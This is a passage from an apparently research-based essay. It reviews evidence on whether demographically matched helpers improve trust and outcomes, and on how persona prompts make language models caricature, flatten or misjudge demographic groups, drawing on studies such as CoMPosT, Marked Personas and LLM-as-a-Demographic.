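Unlike the photograph in Oakland, a video includes advice, but it still doesn't allow conversation. This makes it the closest human equivalent of a chatbot whose maker changes the face on the screen but keeps the text the same.

In *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*, Loeb, Ravenell and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,904 American adults aged 40 or over to watch one of eight videos about prostate cancer. They wrote one script about screening and another about clinical trials, and filmed four men delivering each: a Black doctor, a White doctor, a Black patient and a White patient. Viewers then said how much of the information they trusted.

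| Share who trusted all or most of the information | Black viewers (1,703) | White viewers (1,201) |
|---|---|---|
| Black presenter | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| White presenter | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| Doctor | 72.5% | 78.6% |
| Patient | 64.6% | 72.0% |

Black viewers trusted the Black presenters about eight points more, while the presenter's race made no significant difference to White viewers' trust. Black viewers also trusted presenters who were doctors more, by about the same amount, so a persona's supposed profession may affect trust as much as its race does.

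However, only two Black men and two White men appeared in the videos, and the Black presenters may have been more convincing. White viewers also leaned slightly towards them, with odds of high trust 1.18 times as great for a Black presenter as for a White one, compared with 1.48 times among Black viewers. A rough test of the difference between these ratios, using their published margins of error, gives a z-score of about 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The trial is therefore good evidence that Black adults trusted these Black presenters more, but weak evidence that they responded to race differently from White adults.

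The script was the same whoever read it, so the additional trust didn't come from better information. Loeb and colleagues asked viewers about the video but did not track who went for screening, so the eight-point effect on trust could come with a smaller effect on behaviour, or none.

### Teachers and role models

A schoolteacher spends a whole year with a child, which allows time for slower influences. In 1986 Tennessee began Project STAR, a class-size experiment that randomly assigned pupils and teachers to classrooms within each school, so chance also determined which Black children had a Black teacher. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers*, Gershenson, Hart and colleagues (2022) followed the pupils through college records until they were about 30. Because some children later left or changed classes for non-random reasons, the researchers based their estimates on the teachers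 each child would have had under the original assignment.

Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher between kindergarten and third grade were about 6 percentage points more likely to enrol in college than Black schoolmates who had none. Overall, 31 per cent of the Black pupils enrolled. Nearly all of the increase was in two-year colleges, and the researchers found no clear effect on the number who finished a degree.

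They also estimate a rise of about 9 points in high school graduation, but that figure is much less certain because the records are missing for 63 per cent of the Black pupils. If every missing pupil graduated, which is unlikely, the rise shrinks to about 1 point. Gershenson and colleagues found a similar pattern in North Carolina. Their data cover more recent pupils across the whole state, but nobody assigned teachers at random.

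Having a Black teacher did not significantly affect White pupils in the long run, which suggests that the Black teachers were not simply better at teaching. They may have expected more of Black children, or understood them better. Gershenson and colleagues also discuss role models. A child who has met few graduates of her own race may conclude that college is not for people like her, and a Black teacher is evidence to the contrary. In theory, role models should have more influence when teacher and pupil have more in common. In North Carolina, Black men had stronger effects on Black boys, and Black women on Black girls. The researchers call the evidence for role models suggestive.

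Better test scores and attendance in the early years account for only about a third of the effect on college enrolment, so much of the effect may have come through something schools don't measure. A short trial of a tutoring program could miss such an influence if it measured only test scores. But a tutoring program with a Black character would be poor evidence that college is open to a Black child, because the character never went to college. The program could tell the child about real people who did, and the default assistant could do the same.

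### Newborns

A doctor may also know more about the needs of their own group, or take more care with its members. Researchers can look for these effects in newborns, who are too young to trust a doctor or talk to one.

An influential study of births in Florida between 1992 and 2015 reported that about 0.9 per cent of Black babies died in hospital when a White doctor looked after them, compared with 0.4 per cent under a Black doctor. For White babies the rate was 0.3 per cent either way. After adjusting for insurance, hospital, doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses, the study still found that a Black doctor lowered a Black baby's risk by 0.13 percentage points, or about a sixth. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the research in her dissent from the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on affirmative action.

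Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same data and reproduced the result. They then noticed that none of the 65 diagnoses was for a birth weight below 1,500 grams. Hospital records split that condition into 30 codes, each too uncommon to make the list. Babies this small are rare, but in 2007 they accounted for 81 per cent of deaths among Black newborns in the United States.

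This matters because White doctors treated more of the smallest Black babies. Of the Black newborns in their care, 3.4 per cent had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.4 per cent of those under Black doctors. The resulting error is roughly

*γ* × (*ρ*<sub>B</sub> − *ρ*<sub>W</sub>),

where *γ* is the amount by which very low birth weight raises the chance of death. The two *ρ* terms give the difference between Black and White babies in how common the condition is, among the patients of Black doctors (B) and White doctors (W). The paper puts *γ* at about 18 percentage points, *ρ*<sub>B</sub> at 0.002 and *ρ*<sub>W</sub> at 0.023, so the error is about 18 × (0.002 − 0.023) = −0.38 points. The unadjusted benefit of having a Black doctor was 0.49 points, so birth weight explains more than three-quarters of it.

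When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single marker for very low birth weight and kept the other controls, the estimated benefit fell from 0.13 to 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.04. A modest benefit is still within the margin of error, and a statistically significant one of about 0.12 points remains if the analysis doesn't adjust for hospital or doctor. But the finding is no longer good evidence that Black doctors keep more Black babies alive.

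Research on personas could go wrong in the same way. If users choose their own assistant, those who choose one with a matching persona may do better because their problems were easier.

### Helping without a reward

Politicians have a reason to help people who can vote for them, which makes it hard to tell whether they also care about those people. David Broockman separated these motives in a field experiment published in 2013. He emailed nearly 7,000 American state legislators under a name that suggested a Black sender, asking for help signing up for unemployment benefits. He randomly varied whether the sender claimed to live in the legislator's district or far away from it.

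Legislators who were not Black were much less likely to answer the man from far away, who could not vote for them, while Black legislators mostly still answered him. Broockman concluded that Black legislators had a stronger personal motivation to help Black people. Answering an email is a small favour, and because legislators' race was not randomly assigned, other differences between them could explain part of the result. Still, the result fits Mansbridge's account of Carol Moseley-Braun, who fought the Confederate flag patent without any pressure from voters.

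A chatbot replies to everyone, even without this motivation. But its developers must decide how much to spend on finding and fixing errors that affect a small group, and giving the chatbot that group's identity doesn't change their motives.

### Which effects could a machine reproduce?

| Possible source of the benefit | Could a face or name produce it? | Does it need a real member of the group? |
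|---|---|---|
| Trust at first sight | Yes, if viewers react as they did to the videos | No |
| Easier conversation | Probably not, since the wording matters too | Unclear |
| Knowledge of the group's needs | No | No, if the knowledge is on record |
| A role model | No, beyond what fiction can do | Yes |
| Motivation to help without reward | No | A person has to have it, usually but not always a member |

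Trust at first sight is the easiest to copy, and trials with virtual health assistants can test it directly.

Conversation is the hardest to classify. The Oakland doctors had no script, so nobody knows whether the men responded to what the Black doctors said, how they said it, or the belief that the doctor had lived a life like theirs. A model could learn the phrasing, but it could produce that belief only by deceiving people. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* calls the research on why matching works inconclusive, with mixed support for communication and trust as explanations. It recommends studying the causes so that all health workers can learn whatever helps. If the benefit comes from good explanations and patient answers to a man's doubts about vaccines, the default assistant could learn those too.

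Personas are appealing partly because matching human helpers are scarce. Black Americans make up about 13 per cent of the population but only 4 per cent of doctors, and schools would need roughly 250,000 more Black teachers for the workforce to reflect the population. Software could quickly give every user a helper with a matching face. In the Oakland study, however, seeing a Black doctor's face had no detectable effect on its own, and the large differences appeared only after patients talked with a doctor who was actually Black.

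## How persona prompts produce caricature

A persona can work as the Oakland doctors' conversations did only if it changes what the model writes, and that change can easily go too far.

In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write online forum comments as different kinds of people. On how to read guitar music, the comments written as "a man" praised a guide's step-by-step explanations. One comment written as "a nonbinary person" described an "empowering journey" of self-expression and hardly mentioned reading music. On cars, the simulated man reviewed his new Ford Mustang, while the simulated nonbinary person wanted a vehicle with a gender-neutral design. On computers and electronics, "a person" wrote about computers, but the simulated nonbinary person again wrote about identity.

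*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) classes persona-prompted text as a caricature if a reader can tell it apart from ordinary text on the topic and it also exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona at the expense of the topic.

### How CoMPosT scores a persona

To score the nonbinary commenter on computers, for example, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers generate 100 comments on computers by "a nonbinary person". They also generate comments on computers by "a person" (the default persona), and comments by "a nonbinary person" on no particular topic (the default topic).
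2. They turn every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns from 80 per cent of the embeddings to separate the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the default persona's, then sorts the remaining 20 per cent. If it does no better than guessing, the text is not a caricature and the test stops.
3. They find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic comments than in the default-persona comments, and the words for which the reverse is true. They average the embeddings for each set of words and subtract one average from the other. This gives an axis that runs from talk about computers to the persona's typical talk.
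4. They measure how closely the comments point along this axis. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.

The final score places the result between the two defaults:

exaggeration = (*c*<sub>answer</sub> − *c*<sub>default persona</sub>) / (*c*<sub>default topic</sub> − *c*<sub>default persona</sub>)

In an invented example, the cosine is 0.10 for the nonbinary person's comments on computers, −0.20 for the default persona and 0.30 for the default topic. The score is (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The comments lie 60 per cent of the way from an ordinary remark about computers to what the model writes as that persona when given no topic.

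The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default, though men and women were the hardest. In forum comments, GPT-4 exaggerated the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas most. In mock interviews based on survey questions, the five most exaggerated personas were the same, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona.

The "woman" persona scored surprisingly low for caricature, which shows a weakness of the method. When given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" reviewed her new vacuum cleaner. This stereotype didn't raise the score because it didn't replace the topic when the prompt supplied one.

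Exaggeration was worst on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships, and finance and business. Cheng and colleagues then narrowed "health" in five steps, to questions such as how much social media harms mental health, and the exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. This is encouraging for assistants, because people usually ask about a particular rash or lease. But exaggeration can still occur on fairly specific topics, such as reading guitar music.

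GPT-4's scores are now history. Later studies mostly use other measures, but they find problems with many of the same groups.

### Marked words

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced the most widely used of these measures in *Marked Personas*. They collected 2,700 self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that set each marked group apart from the unmarked ones, White people and men. A word counts as marked for Asian women only if it distinguishes them from both.

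Raw counts would be misleading because rare words fluctuate by chance. The method therefore adds each word's count in a larger background collection of texts and computes a z-score:

*z* = [ln(*a* / (*A* − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (*B* − *b*))] / √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Here *a* is the word's count in the group's texts plus its count in the background, and *A* is the total number of words in both. The terms *b* and *B* are the same quantities for the comparison group. A word is marked if *z* is above 1.96.

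Suppose "heritage" occurs 60 times in 10,000 words of Hispanic self-descriptions, 5 times in 10,000 words of White ones, and 70 times in a background of 50,000 words. Adding the background to each group makes *a* 130, *b* 75 and both totals 60,000, so *z* is about 3.8 and the word is marked. If "work" occurs 60 times in the Hispanic descriptions, 50 times in the White ones and 270 times in the background, its *z* is only about 0.4.

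The marked words were mostly flattering. GPT-4's persona of a Black woman called her hair a crown passed down from "generations of strong Black women", while its persona of a White man mentioned that his skin reddens in the sun. A filter for insults would not flag either description.

Lutz and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using 15 combinations of race and gender. Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, and male personas generally did best. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worst among racial and ethnic groups. Typical marked words were "resilience" for Black women, "salsa" for Hispanic men and "faith" for Middle Eastern women, while White men got "computer" and "beer".

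Some models also switched languages. When OLMo-2-32B was given a plain instruction to be a Hispanic woman, man or nonbinary person, it wrote 72 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. It never did this with the interview format. Lutz and colleagues connect the switching with the stereotype of Hispanic Americans as perpetual foreigners.

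Their regression results show how much wording can reduce the disparities. The baseline prompt asks for a self-description and simply says "You are a Hispanic woman" or the equivalent. The table gives the standard deviation between groups in the number of marked words under that prompt, and the estimated change when the prompt uses a surname or an interview instead.

| Model | Spread with a plain label | Change with a name | Change with an interview |
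|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 12.7 | −7.3 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.7 | −11.4 | −10.0 |

Using a name in the persona prompt reduces the spread by roughly 40 to 57 per cent, and using an interview reduces it by a little under 40 per cent. The smallest models also start with the smallest disparities, so using a larger model does not protect against them.

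Names may reduce stereotyping partly by making the identity less clear. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A persona whose identity the model doesn't recognise will produce fewer stereotypes but will also do little for a user who wanted an assistant like herself.

### Comparing personas with people

Comparing a model's texts with each other can't show whether real people differ as much. To test this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, telling each to speak from the perspective of a given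 identity, and collected 100 answers per group from each source.

The first test was for misportrayal, defined as a persona sounding more like an outsider's imitation of a group than like the group itself. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Each group had 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity for each of four models. The persona was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people.

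On political questions, the nonbinary persona was closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons, and the persona with impaired vision was closer in 27. In a GPT-4 response about immigration, the persona with impaired vision based its views on sounds and words because it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border. The pattern did not hold for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively.

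The second problem was flattening, meaning that a hundred answers from a persona varied less than a hundred from real members of the group. This held for nearly every model, group and measure. For example, the models often had nonbinary people complain that others ignored their pronouns, while the actual participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they" and someone who wrote about who "qualifies" as nonbinary. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 started producing gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

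Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, but a newer audit found similar differences. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what they do on an average day and which values guide their decisions. In May 2025, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using 1,512 personas. Some prompts gave only a race, while the most detailed also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

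The table shows some of the words that distinguished each group's texts from those of White personas. The last column instead shows some of the words that distinguished the human groups.

| Group | Words marked in the models' texts | Words marked in people's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz, uplift | friends, career, tech, home |
| Native American | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | business, festival, learn, morals |
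| Asian | immigrant, kimchi, parents, heritage | anime, games, math, student |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | god, technical, design, hope |
| White | hiking, midwest, honesty, town | husband, southern, house, children |

The models' responses were also more positive in tone than the participants'. On a scale from −1 to 1, one program that rates emotional tone gave responses from Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and those from Hispanic participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", because praise for resilience and cultural pride still reduces people to a role.

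When the prompt gave only a race, texts from White personas scored 1.68 for variety of meaning, compared with 1.39 for Black, 1.19 for Hispanic, 1.11 for Asian and 1.10 for Native American personas. Human-written texts scored between 1.86 and 1.97 for every group. The models' texts were therefore less varied than people's for every group, and the gap was much larger for minority groups.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the prompts told the models which race to be, while the survey asked people to describe themselves. An earlier experiment, which Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky used as their human baseline, suggests that this difference matters. Black and White Americans described themselves, then did so again while imagining they were of the other race. The descriptions that White participants wrote while imagining they were Black contained the most stereotypes. People also exaggerate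 when they have only a label to go on. But the models in the 2025 audit kept returning to race even when the prompt included a job and a family situation.

### Adding more detail

An obvious remedy is to describe the character in more detail. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* tested whether this makes personas more distinct. The researchers started with age and gender, then added education, decision-making style, and background. For each character, they averaged the model's activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the distance between every pair of averages.

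The characters moved closer together as the personas became richer. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between them fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest, and in two other models it fell by about 54 per cent. The researchers call this "persona manifold collapse", the manifold being the region that the characters occupy inside the model. Neither longer prompts nor different phrasing fully explained it. Some combinations of attributes were much more stable than others, with education and gender among the more stable and income and political identity among the least.

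A model can thus exaggerate the differences between groups and still make individuals too similar. However, distances between activations are not the same as differences in text. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, fuller profiles slightly increased the overall variety of the answers, from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71 with the full profile. More detail may therefore help a little, but people's answers were still more varied, at 1.91.

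The added detail can also cause the exaggeration. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed personas in simulated social networks and found that the personas' written instructions, more than their demographic labels, made the networks diverge.

### Why training leads here

Most text doesn't state who wrote it. A blind woman who posts about mortgage rates has no reason to mention her sight, so a model can't learn from her post how blind women write about mortgages. The words "blind woman" are more likely to appear where blindness is the subject, and the author may well be sighted. A model trained to continue text will therefore associate the label with writing about the group, much of it by outsiders.

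This account explains the odd result for White personas. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that identifies someone as White. Wang and colleagues also found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote. This fits the account because names accompany people's own writing more often than racial labels do.

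Models also assign demographic identities based on personality traits. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models the results of personality tests and had them invent matching people. When the results showed the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that covers coldness and aggression, several models produced too many LGBTQ+ and nonbinary characters.

The training objective, which Wang and colleagues blame for flattening, can't be the whole cause. It rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If 70 per cent of the relevant texts express one view and 30 per cent another, a model scores best by giving them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, which preserves the minority view.

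Post-training is a more likely cause. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in these comparisons, meaning that raters systematically prefer familiar text. If training on these preferences squared the two probabilities and rescaled them, the 70 to 30 split would become about 84 to 16. A shift like this, repeated over many choices of word and detail, would leave few unusual characters.

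Some direct evidence links post-training to reduced variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. In the study of persona manifold collapse, adding attributes shrank the distances by about 35 per cent in the Qwen model before post-training and 59 per cent after it, so post-training strengthens the effect but isn't its only cause.

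### When the difference is real

Defenders of personas can reply that groups do differ. A persona that made no difference would be pointless, and some of the words researchers count as marked may be accurate. The table above partly supports this reply, since the human groups had marked words too. The rule Lutz and colleagues apply to self-descriptions is a sensible warning against tokenism, but it would make even an accurate difference look like a fault.

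CoMPosT counts a portrayal as caricature only if it is exaggerated as well as detectably different. But it measures exaggeration against the model's own default text, so an accurate portrayal of a group whose members mention their identity more often could be scored as exaggerated. Determining whether the difference is too large requires a comparison with real people.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made such a comparison with survey answers in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. For each question, they calculated η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They then subtracted the η² for real people from the model's.

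Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 per cent among people and up to 67 per cent in a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the link with politics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Part of such a gap can come from flattening, because a model that gives the same answer for every conservative leaves no variation within the group. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models estimated a probability for each possible answer.

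The most striking examples concern politics and may not carry over to race. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic profile moved a model's survey answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and that racial attributes had the weakest effect. A persona can also exaggerate a group in one model and have little effect in another. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), a nonbinary persona moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's political answers clearly to the left but barely changed those of Llama models. The size of the shift doesn't show whether the answers match the group's actual judgments.

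Stereotypes often come from real differences between groups. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) draws on a "kernel-of-truth" account from psychology, in which people judge a trait to be representative of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere. Suppose 10 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of everyone else play a certain instrument. The instrument is five times as common in the group, yet nine members in ten don't play it. Portraying every member as a player would reflect a real difference but misrepresent most of the group.

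A difference can also be real but irrelevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that models should recognise differences between groups when there is a legitimate reason to, and that doing so in the wrong situation treats those differences as rigid. An assistant helping a blind user set up a laptop is right to mention screen readers without being asked, but it should not bring up her blindness when she asks about immigration policy.

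## Whether a persona reflects the judgments of its group

A persona that writes in clichés could still judge things as its group does. A user who asks whether her manager's remark was offensive may want to know how people like her would take it, and an accurate answer would be useful even if it contained a few stock phrases. Sociodemographic prompting means giving a model a demographic profile to try to make its judgments match those of people with that profile. Researchers can test it with texts that many people have already rated, if those people also stated their race, gender, age and education.

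Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran this test on 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They had 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were, or how intimate tweets were, always on a five-point scale. The test works as follows:

1. The model reads a text and the five options. It gets no profile, a profile with one attribute ("In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White"), or a profile with two.
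2. The researchers record the probability that the model gives to each option.
3. They compare these probabilities with the spread of ratings from real members of the group.
4. They subtract the score without a profile from the score with one. A positive result means that the profile moved the model towards the group.

The score is *s* = 1 − EMD/4. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they would move. The score ranges from 0, when two groups are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match perfectly.

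One of the Reddit comments tells men to stop telling women what they can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it, and the table compares their ratings with Llama 70B's.

| | Not offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
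| Model with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The man profile raised the match with men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91, but the woman profile raised the match with women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67. The average rating was the same for both groups, but the women disagreed more with one another. With the woman profile, the model put nearly all its probability on an answer that only half of the women gave.

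### Who gained and who lost

With no profile, the models' ratings were closest overall to those of White and college-educated people. They matched White annotators' ratings more closely than Black annotators', and this gap averaged 0.089 in base models, which have only been pre-trained, and 0.047 after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to about 19 per cent of the predicted ratings being one step further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'.

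The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because some groups had more ratings per text and a larger set of ratings is easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues cut every group to one rating per text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White people's ratings more closely than Black people's. The models matched men and women almost equally well. The default assistant's judgments on such questions are therefore already closer to some groups' than to others', and a persona might in principle correct this.

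On average, profiles barely changed how closely the instruction-tuned models matched people's judgments, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought the models closer to White people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but further from women, Asian people, Black people, and people with graduate degrees. Telling a model that it was Black lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.033 (uncertainty range 0.020 to 0.048).

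The harm was greatest on offensiveness. On intimacy it was reliable only for Black annotators, at 0.018, and on politeness it was not reliable for any minority group. The next table gives the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

| Profile | Group's real difference from the average rating | Change in the models' ratings | Change in match |
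|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |

The loss for Black women was the largest in the study, equivalent to moving another 35 per cent of the predicted ratings one step away from the real ones.

### Why the profiles missed

Women rated the comments' offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, but the woman profile raised the models' ratings. Black annotators found the comments more offensive than the average annotator did, and the Black profile exaggerated this difference by about half. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile brings out a stereotype of the group as quick to find comments offensive.

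Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that started at the overall average would be 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and a rise of 0.080 would bring it closer, to 0.028 too high. The profiles made the ratings less accurate because the instruction-tuned models' ratings were generally not too low to begin with, so raising them tended to move them further from people's ratings.

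The same shift helped on politeness. With no profile, the models rated the emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated them at 0.58. Profiles mostly raised the models' ratings and so improved the match, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from other people. For example, Asian annotators found the emails less polite than other people did, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. So even the gains came mostly from correcting the models' generally low ratings, and had little to do with the group in the prompt.

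Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 of the models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, profiles improved the match for every group, and the split between groups appeared only afterwards. Instruction tuning is therefore a likely source of the problem, but base models are not a better choice, because profiles improved their match by only 0.014 on average, while the tuned models were already 0.077 ahead without a profile. Larger models matched people better in general but did not make better use of profiles. The test did not include the leading commercial systems.

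The interview format reduced stereotypes in Lutz and colleagues' study, but it made results worse when Occhipinti and colleagues tried it. The average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups, and the loss for Black annotators grew from 0.027 to 0.035. A prompt that makes a persona's prose less clichéd can therefore make its judgments less representative.

### Mixed results elsewhere

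Some earlier results were more encouraging. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance on public issues. Demographic profiles raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and most of the benefit was on toxicity and sentiment.

Only two of the seven datasets Beck and colleagues used came with the annotators' real profiles. For the other five, they borrowed profiles from one of those two, prompted the model with five profiles for each text, and took a majority vote over its answers. A gain on those datasets shows that asking a model from several viewpoints can help it guess the majority's answer, but not that any profile matched its group. On the two datasets with real profiles, giving the two best models the annotator's own profile raised their accuracy by 1 to 4 points,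 and they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Paraphrasing the instruction changed up to 35 per cent of one model's predictions.

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models to rate how offensive or polite a text was, with and without naming a demographic group whose view they should predict. When the question named no group, all nine models gave ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black participants would find a comment, but did not help or hurt GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting how polite Black participants would find an email. The human ratings come from the same collection that Occhipinti and colleagues used for these two tasks, so although the studies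 support each other's findings about models, they are not independent evidence of how people judge such texts.

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, compared three models with African American, Hispanic and White annotators, divided into those under 36 and those over 38. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews and answered commonsense questions, with and without a persona matching the annotators' group. Most differences were very small. The personas worsened the match especially for older African Americans, mainly in Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. Yet older African Americans were among the groups the models matched best without a persona, so the default assistant doesn't favour White people over Black people on every task.

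Yang and colleagues also tested personas on hate speech, and Mistral-Medium labelled posts significantly more accurately under 11 of the 21. The dataset doesn't record who the annotators were, so this improvement can't show that a persona matched its group's judgments. The personas that helped Mistral most were also mostly the same whichever group a post was about, with "atheist", "White" and "not lonely" near the top.

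Researchers are split. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. About 29 per cent reached a positive conclusion and 31 per cent a negative one. But 47 per cent of the positive papers did not specify which racial groups they had examined, and 35 per cent did not specify which genders. Of those that did, fewer than half included marginalised groups. A positive conclusion may therefore mean only that the study left out the people whom the model represents worst. Even Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave out nonbinary and Hispanic annotators, because the data included too few of them.

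### Less biased but less accurate

A persona might at least make a model less prejudiced against its own group. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, examined this with BBQ, a test designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In one example, Maria and Paul often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is weak. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Answering "Maria" follows the stereotype, while answering "Paul" goes against it. Other questions come with enough information to answer them.

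Luz de Araujo and Roth gave seven models 162 personas, plus 30 phrasings of "helpful assistant" and a version with no persona, and ranked all 193. The bias benchmark BBQ has questions about the groups that 18 of these personas represent. On questions about their own group, all 18 ranked better on bias but worse on accuracy than they did overall. The woman persona tied for the best rank on bias against women and the worst rank on accuracy about them.

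Both results have the same cause. When the text was unclear, personas often named a member of their own group instead of answering that nobody could tell. Compared with the average persona, they did this 6 percentage points more often when the question was unflattering ("Who is weak?") and 13 points more often when it wasn't. Every such answer is wrong, but the flattering ones cancel out stereotyped ones in the bias score. For unclear questions, that score is

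bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1).

Suppose a model answers 100 unclear questions about a woman and a man.

| Invented case | "Can't tell" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Woman persona | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0 |

With the woman persona, the model gives more stereotyped answers than it does without a persona. Its bias score still falls to zero because it also gives many more answers that go against the stereotype.

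This favouritism could mislead a user who describes a dispute with a colleague and asks who was at fault. If her account doesn't settle the matter, an assistant that sides with its persona's group may please her but be wrong. The models are old, and the loss of accuracy was moderate. When the text didn't supply the answer to a question about their own group, personas were about 4 to 9 points less accurate than the average persona. When it did, they were very slightly more accurate.

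### Predicting individuals

Even an accurate picture of a group may provide little information about one member. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. They then repeated the test with less information. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

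| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Demographics predicted answers about as accurately as the full profile, but neither improved much on an empty profile. The gain was 0.012, or 0.07 of a point on a seven-point scale. The 14 demographic facts also included religion, income and political party, so race and gender alone would probably add even less. The full profile did better than demographics on correlation, which measures how well it predicted who would give higher answers than others. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income.

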